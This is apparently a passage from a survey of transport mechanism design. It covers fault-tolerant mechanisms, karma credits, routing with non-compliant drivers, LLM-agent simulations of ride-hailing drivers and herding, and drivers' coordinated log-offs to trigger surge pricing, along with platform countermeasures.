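VCG payments don't guarantee honesty when a coordinator replaces exact optimization with something faster, such as a learned method that schedules power plants at nearly the lowest cost. Tacchetti and colleagues describe RegretNet, which uses neural networks to choose both the allocation and the payments. It rediscovered known optimal auctions and raised more revenue than earlier designs in cases where the optimum is unknown. Its training penalizes any gain a bidder could make by lying, which keeps the gain small in tests but doesn't prove that it is zero. Mechanisms designed by reinforcement learning raise the same concern.

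### Mechanisms that tolerate a few unpredictable people

In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) studies mechanisms that can cope with a limited number of people like the spiteful Fay. Up to k of the n players may be "faulty", meaning they may do anything at all, whether from confusion, malice or motives the mechanism doesn't cover. Nobody knows which players are faulty, only that there are at most k. Eliaz gives the example of Arab citizens of Israel who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home on election day to punish Barak.

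Eliaz asks two things of a mechanism:

1. Following the recommended action must be best for each ordinary player, whatever the faulty players do, as long as the other ordinary players follow it too.
2. The outcome must remain one that the designer considers acceptable, even if up to k players depart from the plan.

VCG passes the first test because bidding honestly is each participant's best strategy, whatever the others bid. But it fails the second test if the designer cares about prices, because Fay can raise them by acting alone.

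Eliaz proves that suitable mechanisms exist for a broad class of goals if there are at least three players and k < n/2 − 1. This allows up to 48 faulty players out of 100, one out of five, and none out of three, so the theorem doesn't help against Fay. The goal must also meet a technical condition and give no single player a veto over an outcome that everyone else ranks first.

Tolerating 48 bad actors out of 100 depends on the strong assumption that the players know one another's preferences. The designer can then compare their reports, so a minority of false ones stands out. That assumption may be realistic for a few firms that have traded for years, but not for thousands of commuters, whose private needs are what a traffic coordinator is trying to learn.

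*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds immunity, a requirement that Eliaz leaves out, which means that a limited number of unpredictable players can't make the others worse off. VCG clearly lacks it. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) modifies VCG for people who accept tasks in good faith but may be unable to finish them.

### Credits instead of money

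Even when everyone bids honestly, Dana may bid $10 for a slot because she needs it badly or because she is rich. Elokda, Censi and colleagues argue in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) that this is why people resist road pricing. Critics of tolled express lanes call them "Lexus lanes". Vickrey proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but Manhattan didn't charge drivers a congestion toll until January 2025, and then at a peak rate of $9 instead of the planned $15.

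Honesty is hard to reward without payments. If a coordinator asks drivers how urgent their trips are, they will all choose the highest answer. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, for a single allocation without payments, the only efficient rules under which no one gains by lying let people chosen at random take what they like best.

Repeating the allocation can make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a fast lane has room for half of all commuters on each of two days, and everyone gets one token, good for one entry. Each day, a trip is equally likely to be worth L (low urgency) or H (high urgency). Honesty is hardest to encourage when everyone else saves their token for the second day. Using a token for a low-urgency trip on the first day then earns L for certain. Saving it gives a one-half chance of a place on the second day, for a trip worth (L + H)/2 on average, so its expected value is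 (L + H)/4. If H is more than 3L, saving is better, and honesty on the first day is best whatever others do.

Karma credits extend this to a resource that people share indefinitely. People bid credits, which can't be bought or sold, and the highest bidders win and give up the credits they bid. At the end of the day, the coordinator divides those credits equally among everyone. If Dana, Eli and Fay start with 9 credits each, and Dana and Eli win tonight with bids of 3, each driver receives 2 credits. Dana and Eli now have 8 and Fay has 11, so she can outbid them when she really needs to charge.

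In *CARMA*, Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022) simulated 9,000 commuters at a bottleneck where a fast lane had a fifth of the capacity. Compared with no policy, karma cut average queuing by 20% and travel costs by 30%, almost the same reductions as under an optimal toll. In another simulation, a fifth of the commuters had high incomes and valued their time six times as much as the rest. Under the toll, the high earners filled the fast lane while everyone else queued for 37 minutes on average, no better off than without a policy. Under karma, both groups had equal access to the fast lane and queued equally.

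Whether this is fairer depends on whether we can compare needs between people. On one common view in transport economics, the toll is fair because everyone bears the same cost in money. Fast-lane drivers pay it as a toll, and the others pay it in waiting time. Elokda and colleagues reply that a dollar doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. They propose to maximize Nash welfare, which multiplies people's gains together:

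(Dana's gain) × (Eli's gain) × (Fay's gain)

Each gain is measured against an outcome that is bad for everyone, such as having no policy at all. If Fay exaggerates all her needs tenfold, the product of everyone's gains is ten times larger for every allocation, so the best allocation stays the same.

But this also ignores real differences in need. A home-care worker who must be on time every day gets no more priority than an office worker who is occasionally late for a meeting. In the CARMA simulations, commuters with constant needs gained less than those with rare emergencies, but still more than under the toll, which gave them nothing. Elokda and colleagues would allow extra weight for groups such as emergency carers, but the coordinator would then have to check who qualifies. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to tolls, because nobody in the model benefits from the revenue, which a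 city could spend on buses or return to poorer drivers.

Real people seem to manage karma reasonably well. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) had 400 online participants bid against each other in pairs for 50 rounds, with pay that depended on winning when their assigned urgency was high. In 19 of the 20 groups, total scores beat the expected result of random allocation, by up to 17%. When participants were ranked by their gains, every tenth except the bottom one did better than the same tenth under random allocation. The bottom tenth consisted largely of people who had stopped playing, and a commuter who forgets to bid would lose out in the same way. The gains fell well short of theory, mainly because people bid too much when their urgency was low.

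US food banks have used a similar system to bid for donated food, which increased both participation and donations. But food banks have staff to plan their bids, and *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) lists as an open question how ordinary users would learn to bid well.

Credits also limit the harm that hostile bidders can do, because they can block someone only by winning, which uses up credits. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, studied a version with a fixed starting budget, where winners pay their own bids. A user entitled to a tenth of the days would ideally get the tenth that matter most to her. If she bids a random amount on those days, she can secure about 59% of the ideal's value in the long run, even if everyone else conspires against her. With a fixed bid, she could secure only half, because her rivals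 would know exactly what to beat. No mechanism can guarantee everyone more than about 63%. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) cautions that such defensive bidding can be too conservative when nobody is hostile.

Fake accounts are a more serious threat, since each one would receive a share of the credits every day. Even real users can pile up credits if they travel when the road is empty and never need to bid. Elokda and colleagues prevent this by capping balances at three times the average, with almost no effect on performance. A cap doesn't stop someone from opening a second account, so the coordinator still has to verify identities. Tying accounts to number plates would not be enough, because wealthy people could buy extra cars, as they did when Chinese cities rationed driving by number plate.

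## Instructions people can refuse: routing and driver repositioning

Honest reports help a coordinator make a good plan, but people still have to carry it out. A navigation app can recommend a slower road to relieve congestion, and a ride-hailing platform can ask an idle driver to cross town, but the driver can refuse. The harm from refusals depends on the plan. In the simplest routing example, a few refusals add almost nothing to total travel time. In one simulated city, drivers who refused most of their instructions left everyone better off.

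### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Suppose 1,000 commuters drive between the same two towns. Road A is wide and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is short but narrow and takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers uses it. B is never slower than A, so selfish drivers all choose B, and every trip takes 60 minutes.

The average travel time is

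60x · x + 60(1 − x) = 45 + 60(x − ½)²

This is lowest when half the drivers use each road. B then takes 30 minutes, A still takes 60, and the average is 45.

The price of anarchy is the average travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 on any network where the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Real roads clog more abruptly, so the ratio can be much higher. If B took 60x⁴ minutes, the best split would give an average of about 28 minutes, while selfish drivers would still take 60.

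Under the best split, each driver sent to A can save 30 minutes by switching to B, so the split is not an equilibrium. If a share d of them switches, the average travel time rises by 15d² minutes.

| Share of A's drivers who defect | Time on B (minutes) | Average time (minutes) | What the next defector saves (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 10% | 33 | 45.15 | 27 |
| 50% | 45 | 48.75 | 15 |
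| All | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The first defectors do little harm overall because the time they save roughly equals the delay they cause other drivers. One defector saves about 30 minutes and delays each of the 500 drivers on B by 3.6 seconds, for a total delay of 30 minutes. A coordinator designed only to minimize average travel time can therefore tolerate a few defectors. But there is no reason to expect only a few, since defecting saves a driver time until B is as slow as A.

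Drivers could take turns on the slow road, A. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes such a rotation for self-driving cars that follow instructions. In Pigou's example, everyone would average 45 minutes over two days. Human drivers would still be tempted to take B on the days they were assigned A, and expelling those who did from the rotation would not punish them, because they could then take B every day.

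### Steering around selfish drivers

A coordinator can plan for drivers who ignore its instructions. In Stackelberg routing, it first chooses routes for the compliant drivers, on the assumption that the others will then take whichever road is fastest. The term comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm moves first.

In Pigou's example, the coordinator sends compliant drivers to A until half of all traffic is there. This restores the 45-minute average as long as the share of selfish drivers, s, is at most one half. If s is larger, the coordinator sends every compliant driver to A, and the average is 45 + 60(s − ½)² minutes. If 80% of drivers are selfish, the average is 50.4 minutes, so the 20% who comply are enough to achieve almost two-thirds of the possible improvement.

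Routing is harder on larger networks. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) shows that finding the best routes for the compliant drivers is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But when enough drivers comply to reach the optimum, the paper gives a practical way to find their routes and to work out how many drivers can stay selfish.

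Under the plan, only the compliant drivers get slower trips. If exactly half the drivers are selfish, each selfish driver takes 30 minutes and each compliant driver takes 60. The compliant drivers do no worse than they would without a coordinator, but only the drivers who ignored it benefit. *TASR* (2024), a paper on routing that takes drivers' trust into account, criticizes earlier research for ignoring the possibility that compliant drivers who keep getting slower routes than selfish ones will lose trust and eventually opt out.

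Another approach is to treat compliance as a probability and ask enough extra drivers to make up for refusals. Suppose each driver asked to take A agrees 60% of the time, and everyone else takes B. Asking half the drivers puts only 30% of all drivers on A, for an average of 47.4 minutes. Asking 83% gets half of all drivers onto A and restores the optimum. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) simulated a recommender that learned drivers' compliance patterns. It came within 2% of the travel time under perfect compliance but beat a naive recommender by only 0.2%, so learning the patterns added little on that network. Asking more people also means asking the willing ones more often, which is risky if repeated requests make them less willing.

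Self-driving cars would follow such instructions, but their owners might resent them. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulated self-driving cars that gave some weight to the delay they caused others. In the city of Ingolstadt, a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 narrowed the gap between their travel times and those of human drivers. At 0.5, human drivers gained relative to the average and the self-driving cars lost. In Provins, the gap kept narrowing up to a weight of 1. The right weight evidently depends on the city, and carmakers have a reason to lower it if their customers keep arriving late.

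### Whether real drivers accept detours

In theory, route advice that considers everyone's travel time can cut the total by 10–30%, according to Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues in *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial*. The 25% cut in Pigou's example falls within this range, but it requires half the drivers to double their travel time, far more than anyone has been asked to do in field trials.

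*Achieving social routing via navigation apps* (2024) provides the best comparison of what drivers say they will do and what they do. Vosough and Roncoli surveyed 66 drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam, 36 of whom then used a TomTom navigation app that offered the fastest route and a longer one that avoided either residential neighbourhoods or school zones. In every survey scenario, more than 93% of drivers said they would accept a detour. On the road, drivers took the longer route 47% of the time in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam, although the Amsterdam figure is based on only 29 route requests.

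The gap is partly because the survey counted anyone willing to lose up to two minutes on a 20-minute trip. But even when the app's detour added no more than 10% to the journey, drivers took it only about 60% of the time. These were volunteers, so ordinary drivers would probably comply less. Vosough and Roncoli also discuss an earlier trial in the Dutch city of Enschede, in which participants took the recommended detour 31% of the time.

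People comply less when they are asked to sacrifice more, at least in surveys. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* found this for detours meant to relieve congestion and for those meant to cut emissions. According to Vosough and Roncoli, it found that about 80% of people would accept a detour that adds 10% to their journey, and that acceptance drops sharply once a detour adds more than 30%.

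Payments may increase compliance. In the survey by Vosough and Roncoli, the share of drivers willing to lose up to eight minutes to make the city more liveable rose from 6% with a simple message to 33% with a payment of €1. Points worth €2 had about the same effect. But the app did not offer payments, so this result depends on the same kind of survey answers that overstated compliance.

Drivers do not always refuse for selfish reasons, either. In an Amsterdam field trial of another app, drivers often favoured their habits and preferred routes over personalized advice (*Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice*). In Enschede, only 3 of the 13 drivers who explained a refusal said the detour was too long.

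This evidence doesn't show whether people become less willing to comply over time when the burden is unequal. Participants in the five-week Enschede trial were asked to take a detour on only two workdays a week, partly so that they wouldn't feel they were always the ones making the sacrifice. The TomTom app showed drivers how long each route would take, but not how much time their detour saved others.

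One indirect sign that erosion is a real danger comes from the survey by Vosough and Roncoli. Drivers accepted longer detours when they heard that 90% of other drivers had complied, but hearing 50% or 70% made no significant difference. If actual compliance is around half, telling drivers the truth about it may not encourage them much.

### Repositioning drivers in a simulated city

Ride-hailing platforms face a similar problem when they ask idle drivers to move to another zone. Wang and Fielbaum simulated drivers as language-model agents, each instructed to maximize its own net income. The platform offers a driver enough money to cover the cost of the move, but less than the driver would earn by carrying a passenger the same distance. The driver can accept the offer, stay put, or drive to any zone unpaid.

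The researchers compared two policies for deciding which offers to send:

- The reactive policy counts the requests that each zone has just lost and sends idle drivers to cover them with as little travel as possible.
- The anticipatory policy forecasts demand for the next half hour and sends an offer only where the platform expects to earn more in commission than it pays the driver.

They ran each policy with its rules hidden and then with its rules disclosed. To disclose the rules, they gave the agents six paragraphs in plain language, without formulas, at the level of detail the EU's Platform Work Directive requires. The agents answered every question correctly on a comprehension test of these rules.

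The first simulation had ten drivers and three zones, and demand flowed toward a business district in the morning and back in the evening. Disclosure raised drivers' income and the share of requests they served under both policies and with both language models tested, Jev and Claude Haiku 5.5. The agents made fewer unpaid moves once they knew how the platform would direct them.

The platform's profit rose in three of the four cases but fell when Jev agents drove under the reactive policy. That policy responds only after the platform has lost requests, so some unpaid moves help by filling gaps it has left. Profit peaked at about ten unpaid moves per driver. Disclosure cut the average number of these moves from 15.0 to 10.9 for Haiku drivers, which is closer to the peak. For Jev drivers, it cut the average from 9.4 to 4.9, which is further from the peak.

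The second simulation had 500 drivers in Manhattan, all Jev agents, and about 52,000 ride requests drawn from taxi records for one day in March 2016. Disclosure cut the refusal rate for repositioning offers from about 80% to about 25% under both policies, but the consequences differed by policy.

| Manhattan, 500 drivers | Reactive | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's daily profit if every driver complies | $136,500 | $136,600 |
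| Profit with self-interested drivers, rules hidden | $148,000 | $151,000 |
| Profit with self-interested drivers, rules disclosed | $142,600 | $151,300 |
| Effect of disclosure on a driver's daily income | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |
| Effect of disclosure on the share of requests served | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |

Under the reactive policy, disclosing the rules cost the platform 3.7% of its profit because drivers who understood them accepted more of its paid offers to reposition. When the rules were hidden, drivers declined most offers, but many then drove where the platform wanted them without being paid. After disclosure, the platform paid $3,400 more a day for repositioning and earned $2,000 less in commission. Almost half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m., when the policy kept sending drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening peak. By the time the drivers arrived, few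 new passengers were requesting rides.

The anticipatory policy lost nothing from disclosure because its offers were few and cheap, and it made them only where the platform expected to recover the cost. A platform that offers to pay for moves it doesn't need avoids the expense while drivers refuse, but has to pay once they learn to accept.

Under the anticipatory policy, driver income, platform profit and the share of requests served were each 10–12% higher with self-interested drivers than with fully obedient ones, whether or not the platform disclosed its rules. The obedient drivers never moved unless the platform told them to, and the policy sent so few offers that many of them sat for long periods in quiet zones. The self-interested drivers left those zones on their own. The gap was therefore partly due to weak instructions, and obedient drivers might have closed much of it if they had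 been allowed to leave quiet zones.

### Who gains when only some drivers defect

Wang and Fielbaum also mixed 100 or 250 self-interested AI drivers with obedient ones, for a total of 500. Under the reactive policy, each AI driver gained $6–21 a day compared with full compliance, while each obedient driver lost about $3–7. Under the anticipatory policy, the AI drivers gained $71–90 and the obedient drivers gained $2–10.

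The reactive case resembles Pigou's roads, where most of what a defector gains, other drivers lose. Each unpaid move by an AI driver added at most 0.27 trips to the city's total in this case, compared with between 0.82 and 1.40 under the anticipatory policy.

Under the anticipatory policy, only about a third of these moves started in zones where drivers had trouble finding passengers quickly, but that third accounted for 75–89% of the AI drivers' income advantage. A platform could therefore give drivers more freedom to leave those zones and concentrate its paid offers elsewhere.

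The advantage shrank as more drivers used AI. Under the anticipatory policy, it fell from $87–90 a day when 100 drivers used AI to $51–56 when all 500 did. Under the reactive policy, it fell to $3 at most. Obedient drivers under the reactive policy would have good reason to get an AI agent, even though the gains would nearly vanish once everyone had one.

### How far AI agents can stand in for people

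No human driver took part in these simulations. Wang and Fielbaum intended the agents to represent AI assistants that drivers might use, not the drivers themselves. The agents had no memory beyond what was in the prompt, and in the Manhattan simulations they all ran on the same model.

The large fall in refusals also appeared only in Manhattan. In the ten-driver simulation, the agents' average counts imply they refused 17–29% of offers before disclosure and 11–22% afterwards. Refusals rose slightly for Haiku under the anticipatory policy. The fall from 80% to 25% is therefore weak evidence of how many real drivers would change their minds. The explanation for the reactive policy's losses is more convincing, because it depends on what the platform pays for and would apply to any drivers who started accepting more offers.

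People and AI agents responded differently to the same warning in an experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. The experiment used two identical roads that each took 60 minutes when traffic split evenly. Every day, 50 agents running on a GPT model received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, and their trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one of those agents could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction, though less completely.

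Groups of people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

A simulation made up entirely of AI agents could therefore make a coordinator's messages look much more harmful than they would be with human drivers. But if drivers hand their decisions to a few similar models, the same herding could happen on real roads. Ezaki and colleagues found that varying the message helped. The average was 65 minutes when 5 of 20 agents received the tip and warning and the rest saw only the previous day's travel times. It was 71 minutes when all 20 saw the travel times and 95 when all 20 received the warning.

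## Surge pricing and drivers who withhold supply

Besides declining individual trips, drivers can log off the platform for a few minutes. If enough drivers in one place do this together, the fare rises, and they can log back on to collect it. This takes no technical skill, only some agreement among people who often wait in the same car park.

### From a head count to a fare

Surge pricing raises fares automatically when requests outrun available drivers. The higher fare persuades some riders to wait or travel another way, and it attracts drivers from elsewhere. Uber doesn't publish its algorithm, so researchers work with simplified versions. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, use this rule whenever riders outnumber the drivers online:

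fare = base fare + maximum surge fee × (riders − drivers online) ÷ riders

In an example meant to resemble trips from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, D.C., the base fare is $16 and the maximum surge fee is $20. With ten riders and ten drivers online, the fare is $16. If five drivers switch off their apps, the fare rises to $26.

The trick works only if returning drivers can accept trips at the higher fare before the software counts them again and lowers it. Platforms have good reasons to keep some of this delay. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) says that platforms limit how fast prices move because erratic fares annoy riders and because drivers need time to reach a busy area.

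### Reagan National Airport

In May 2019, the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National were raising fares in this way. One driver said they knew when planes would land and all switched off their apps five minutes before. They switched back on when the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19. The drivers said their pay no longer covered their expenses and that Uber was taking 35–40%.

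*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) includes the companies' responses to the coordinated log-offs. Lyft said most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour and that it could deactivate the accounts of drivers who behaved fraudulently. Uber called the practice "neither widespread or permissible" and said it had technical safeguards. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, didn't deny the log-offs and defended them as drivers working together within the companies' terms.

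In 2017, the University of Warwick announced a study in which Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum. One driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes the researchers' list of ways drivers tried to regain control: guessing how the system worked, resisting it, switching to rival apps and gaming it.

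Yu and colleagues quote a driver at Los Angeles airport who wanted someone to hold up a sign telling everyone to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times the normal level. In a 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, Tripathy reports hearing from DiDi researchers that the company had also seen drivers coordinate log-offs.

The practice was not confined to one airport. But a forum post shows only that a driver proposed a log-off. It doesn't show how many others joined or whether the fare rose. Zalmanson told ABC News only that the team had found "some incidents". Uber's claim could be true of its trips as a whole even if log-offs were routine in a few airport car parks.

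### When a log-off pays

Schröder and colleagues analyse the choice as a game between two drivers. The table applies their model to a base fare of $16 and riders who will pay any fare. Its figures are average earnings, because two drivers competing for one rider on equal terms each have an even chance of getting the trip.

| Riders | Maximum surge fee | Both stay on | One stays on, the other logs off | Both log off |
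|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $8 each | $16 and $0 | $13 each |
| 1 | $20 | $8 each | $16 and $0 | $18 each |
| 2 | $10 | $16 each | $21 each | $26 each |

With two riders, each driver is sure of a trip, so each earns more by logging off, whatever the other does. With one rider and a $10 surge, both would earn more by logging off together, but either could then earn $16 instead of $13 by staying online. An agreement to log off should therefore collapse. With a $20 surge, a driver who stays online while the other logs off earns $16, less than the $18 each would earn by logging off together. But a driver who logs off alone earns nothing, so the agreement holds only if each trusts the other.

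An airport just before several planes land resembles the two-rider case because many riders are about to arrive. Drivers waiting there together can also see who is cheating.

Real riders give up when fares rise, which makes a large log-off harder to sustain. Suppose there are 100 drivers and 100 riders, and the most each rider will pay is spread evenly between $16 and $54. The maximum surge fee is again $20. By the formulas of Schröder and colleagues, the drivers earn most as a group if 55 of them log off. The fare rises to $27, about 71 riders accept it, and total earnings rise from $1,600 to about $1,918.

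The gains are very uneven, though. The 45 drivers who stayed on each get a rider at $27. The other 55 compete for the remaining 26 riders and average less than $13, when they would have earned $16 if nobody had logged off. If one of them stayed on instead, the fare would fall by only 20 cents and that driver would earn $26.80. A large group therefore has to take turns logging off, or too few drivers will be willing to do it.

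Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 airport drivers who took turns logging off. Each stayed off for at most 20 minutes and then had to serve a rider before logging off again. The fare rose in short, regular spikes. In a separate calculation with the same figures, log-offs could raise average earnings of $12 an hour by at most about $2.40.

Lowering the maximum surge fee, as happened at Reagan National after the first reports, may not help much. In the example with 100 drivers, cutting the maximum from $20 to $15 would raise the number who had to log off from 55 to 73, but the fare would still reach about $27. Schröder and colleagues suggest giving riders alternatives, such as shared rides and better public transport, so that fewer of them accept a high fare.

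### What price data can and cannot prove

Schröder and colleagues looked for log-offs elsewhere by recording about 28 million Uber price estimates in May and June 2019. The estimates covered 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, and 63 of the routes started at airports. To isolate the surge fee, they subtracted the base fare, which depends on the trip's distance and duration.

At Reagan National, the surge fee repeatedly jumped by about $10 for some 20 minutes at a time between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m. Neither traffic nor aircraft arrivals could explain these spikes, though traffic could explain the longer surges at rush hour. On the evening the researchers show in detail, the correlation between arriving seats and the surge fee was only 0.31, even at the best-fitting time lag. Uber's premium service from the same airport hardly surged at all. Together with the drivers' own account on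 television, this is good evidence that drivers logging off caused at least some of the spikes.

The evidence from other places is weaker. The researchers searched for routes where prices changed as sharply and as often as at Reagan National, and found them in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, among others. They consider drivers logging off a likely explanation but say the data don't prove it. All 12 railway stations had fairly strong surges, perhaps because a train delivers many riders at once. The search also picked out Los Angeles and Lisbon, where the sampled prices lacked such strong, frequent spikes.

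A coordinator can't tell from prices why drivers were offline, either. On May 8, 2019, shortly before the airport story appeared, drivers around the world switched off their apps to protest their pay and working conditions.

Uber's own records could show whether the same drivers repeatedly went offline within seconds of one another and returned at the peak. That would be strong evidence that drivers had planned it together, but weaker evidence that any particular driver was involved. Yu and colleagues show that when fares are falling, a driver can gain by going offline alone and waiting for a better price. Such a driver could easily leave and return at the same moments as the group without having agreed to anything.

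### Price floors

Yu and colleagues are less optimistic than Schröder and colleagues about what drivers gain. In their model of a city centre, all drivers go offline when the fare drops below one threshold and return when it passes a higher one. This can be an equilibrium. A driver who returned early would have to serve riders all over the area and would spend too long reaching them. (At an airport, where riders wait at the terminals, that deterrent is mostly missing.)

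But more drivers keep arriving while the others are offline. When they all return, the platform cuts the fare to find enough riders for them, and many end up with less than the normal fare. Yu and colleagues prove that in markets with enough drivers close to riders, such cycles lower drivers' total earnings after waiting costs. In one example, these earnings fell by 78%.

The two models differ mainly in what happens to the surplus drivers. In Yu and colleagues' model, everyone who arrives eventually gets a trip, so the same number of trips must be sold at a lower average fare. In Schröder and colleagues' model, drivers serve fewer riders at a higher fare, which never drops below the base fare.

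This also explains how a price floor can stop the cycles. If fares rise and fall at the same speed, drivers spend half of each cycle offline. The platform then has to dispatch them at twice the normal rate during the other half, which requires a fare low enough to double demand. A floor above that fare prevents the cycle from repeating.

Suppose five potential riders appear for every driver who arrives, and the values they place on the trip, after the driver's costs, are spread evenly from $0 to $50. At a fare of $40, one rider in five accepts, which matches the supply of drivers. At $30, two in five accept. A fare floor anywhere between $30 and $40 would end the cycles without changing the normal fare.

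The proof assumes a single area where riders and drivers arrive at constant, known rates. It rules out only the cycles described here, and drivers might coordinate in other ways. In the model of Schröder and colleagues, drivers gain from logging off even though their fare has a floor, so a floor alone might not have worked at Reagan National.

A platform could instead raise fares more slowly, so that waiting offline costs drivers more than it earns them. For a driver who makes $20 an hour, fares would have to rise by less than about 33 cents a minute. Yu and colleagues reject this as impractical, because the platform could no longer respond to real shortages.

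### Lockouts and bonuses

Logging off pays only if drivers can return quickly, so a platform could make them wait. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (Tripathy, Bai and Heese, 2023) proposes a freeze period, during which a driver who has logged off can't log back on, and shows that a long enough freeze removes the gain from colluding at no direct cost to the platform. In the two-rider example above, a driver locked out for 20 minutes would probably lose the trip altogether.

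The model leaves out the harm to honest drivers, who may go offline because they need a toilet or their phone has died. Tripathy's dissertation acknowledges that a long freeze could make the platform less attractive to work for, and recommends the shortest freeze that works. Drivers could also spend the freeze working for a rival, and most drivers in the Warwick study already used other apps.

The alternative is to pay a bonus to drivers who stay online after each trip. This avoids punishing anyone for taking a break, but the bonus has to match what drivers would earn by colluding. It is worth paying only if normal fares bring in at least as much revenue as the inflated ones.

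That condition can fail because the platform also takes a share of the higher fares. In Tripathy's model, log-offs can raise the platform's profit when riders are moderately sensitive to waiting. Tripathy suggests this may be why platforms have not acted more forcefully. This is plausible, but the model leaves out the longer-term cost of riders who lose patience and delete the app.

*Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) proposes a more general rule for pay, that drivers' total earnings should rise with the number available. If ten drivers online would earn $200 between them and six would earn $220, the group gains by hiding four. The platform should change its rates so that ten always earn more than six. In the paper's simulations, the platform loses little by assuming that every driver might collude, even when few do, but can lose a lot by ignoring widespread collusion.

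### Pay that makes every trip worth accepting

Drivers can also withhold supply by rejecting individual trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) studies a driver who can see how long each trip will take and can reject it. The work informed a change in how Uber pays drivers, and Nazerzadeh was affiliated with the company.

Uber used to multiply a driver's whole payment during a surge. Suppose the normal rate is $1 a minute and a surge doubles it. A 10-minute trip pays $20 and a 40-minute trip pays $80, so both pay $2 a minute. But the surge may be over by the end of the short trip, and the next trip will then pay only $1 a minute. The driver may earn more by rejecting the short trip and waiting for a long one.

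Garg and Nazerzadeh remove this incentive with a different formula:

surge pay = m × trip length + z × (chance that the surge is over when the trip ends)

Here m is a rate per minute and z is a sum of money. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them average an hour, the chance is 45% for a 10-minute trip and 77% for a 40-minute trip, and it never exceeds 80%. The second part of the payment therefore grows much more slowly than the length of the trip, which compensates drivers for the surge time they use on short trips. With suitable values of m and z, a driver earns most by accepting every trip during a surge.

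Uber's newer additive surge, a simpler version, adds a flat amount to the normal fare, with some adjustment for very long trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh recalculated the pay for about 503,000 trips by drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit service in Texas. Additive surge balanced the value of short and long trips better than multiplying the fare did. But they assumed drivers would keep accepting the same trips, so the comparison doesn't show how drivers would respond.

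Withholding is harder to prevent during ordinary periods. If surges pay far more than normal trips, no formula for normal pay can make it worthwhile for a driver to accept a long trip that might overlap with the next surge.

The formula also doesn't prevent coordinated log-offs, because it covers one driver, in one place, who can't affect when a surge begins. The drivers at Reagan National described their surges in dollars, which is how the app shows additive surge. A flat $10 surge is worth creating even for a short trip.

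*Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) proposes fares that account for place as well as time. Suppose a concert ends at 10 p.m. and fares outside will then jump from $15 to $40. At 9:45, a nearby driver has good reason to refuse a $15 trip across town. Under the paper's proposal, the earlier fare would reflect what the driver gives up by leaving.

Their mechanism plans trips and prices for all areas and periods together, and recalculates them whenever a driver departs from the plan. They prove that accepting every dispatch is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no driver can ever gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened before.

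The proof requires complete information about supply and demand over the whole planning period. Ma, Fang and Parkes leave open how to handle drivers who know more than the platform about local demand, prefer certain areas or can switch to a competitor. The platform's budget may also not balance if drivers depart from the plan. Like most equilibrium results, this one doesn't rule out that a group of drivers could gain by deviating together.

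### Whether opaque pay removes the opportunity

Drivers now find it harder to predict what a trip will pay. In the UK, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, it began setting the rider's price and the driver's pay separately in London, using factors that it only partly discloses. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. After the change, Uber's median share rose, it took as much as 50% of the fare on some trips, and pay became less predictable. Since December 2024, Uber has told drivers its average share for each week, but not for each trip.

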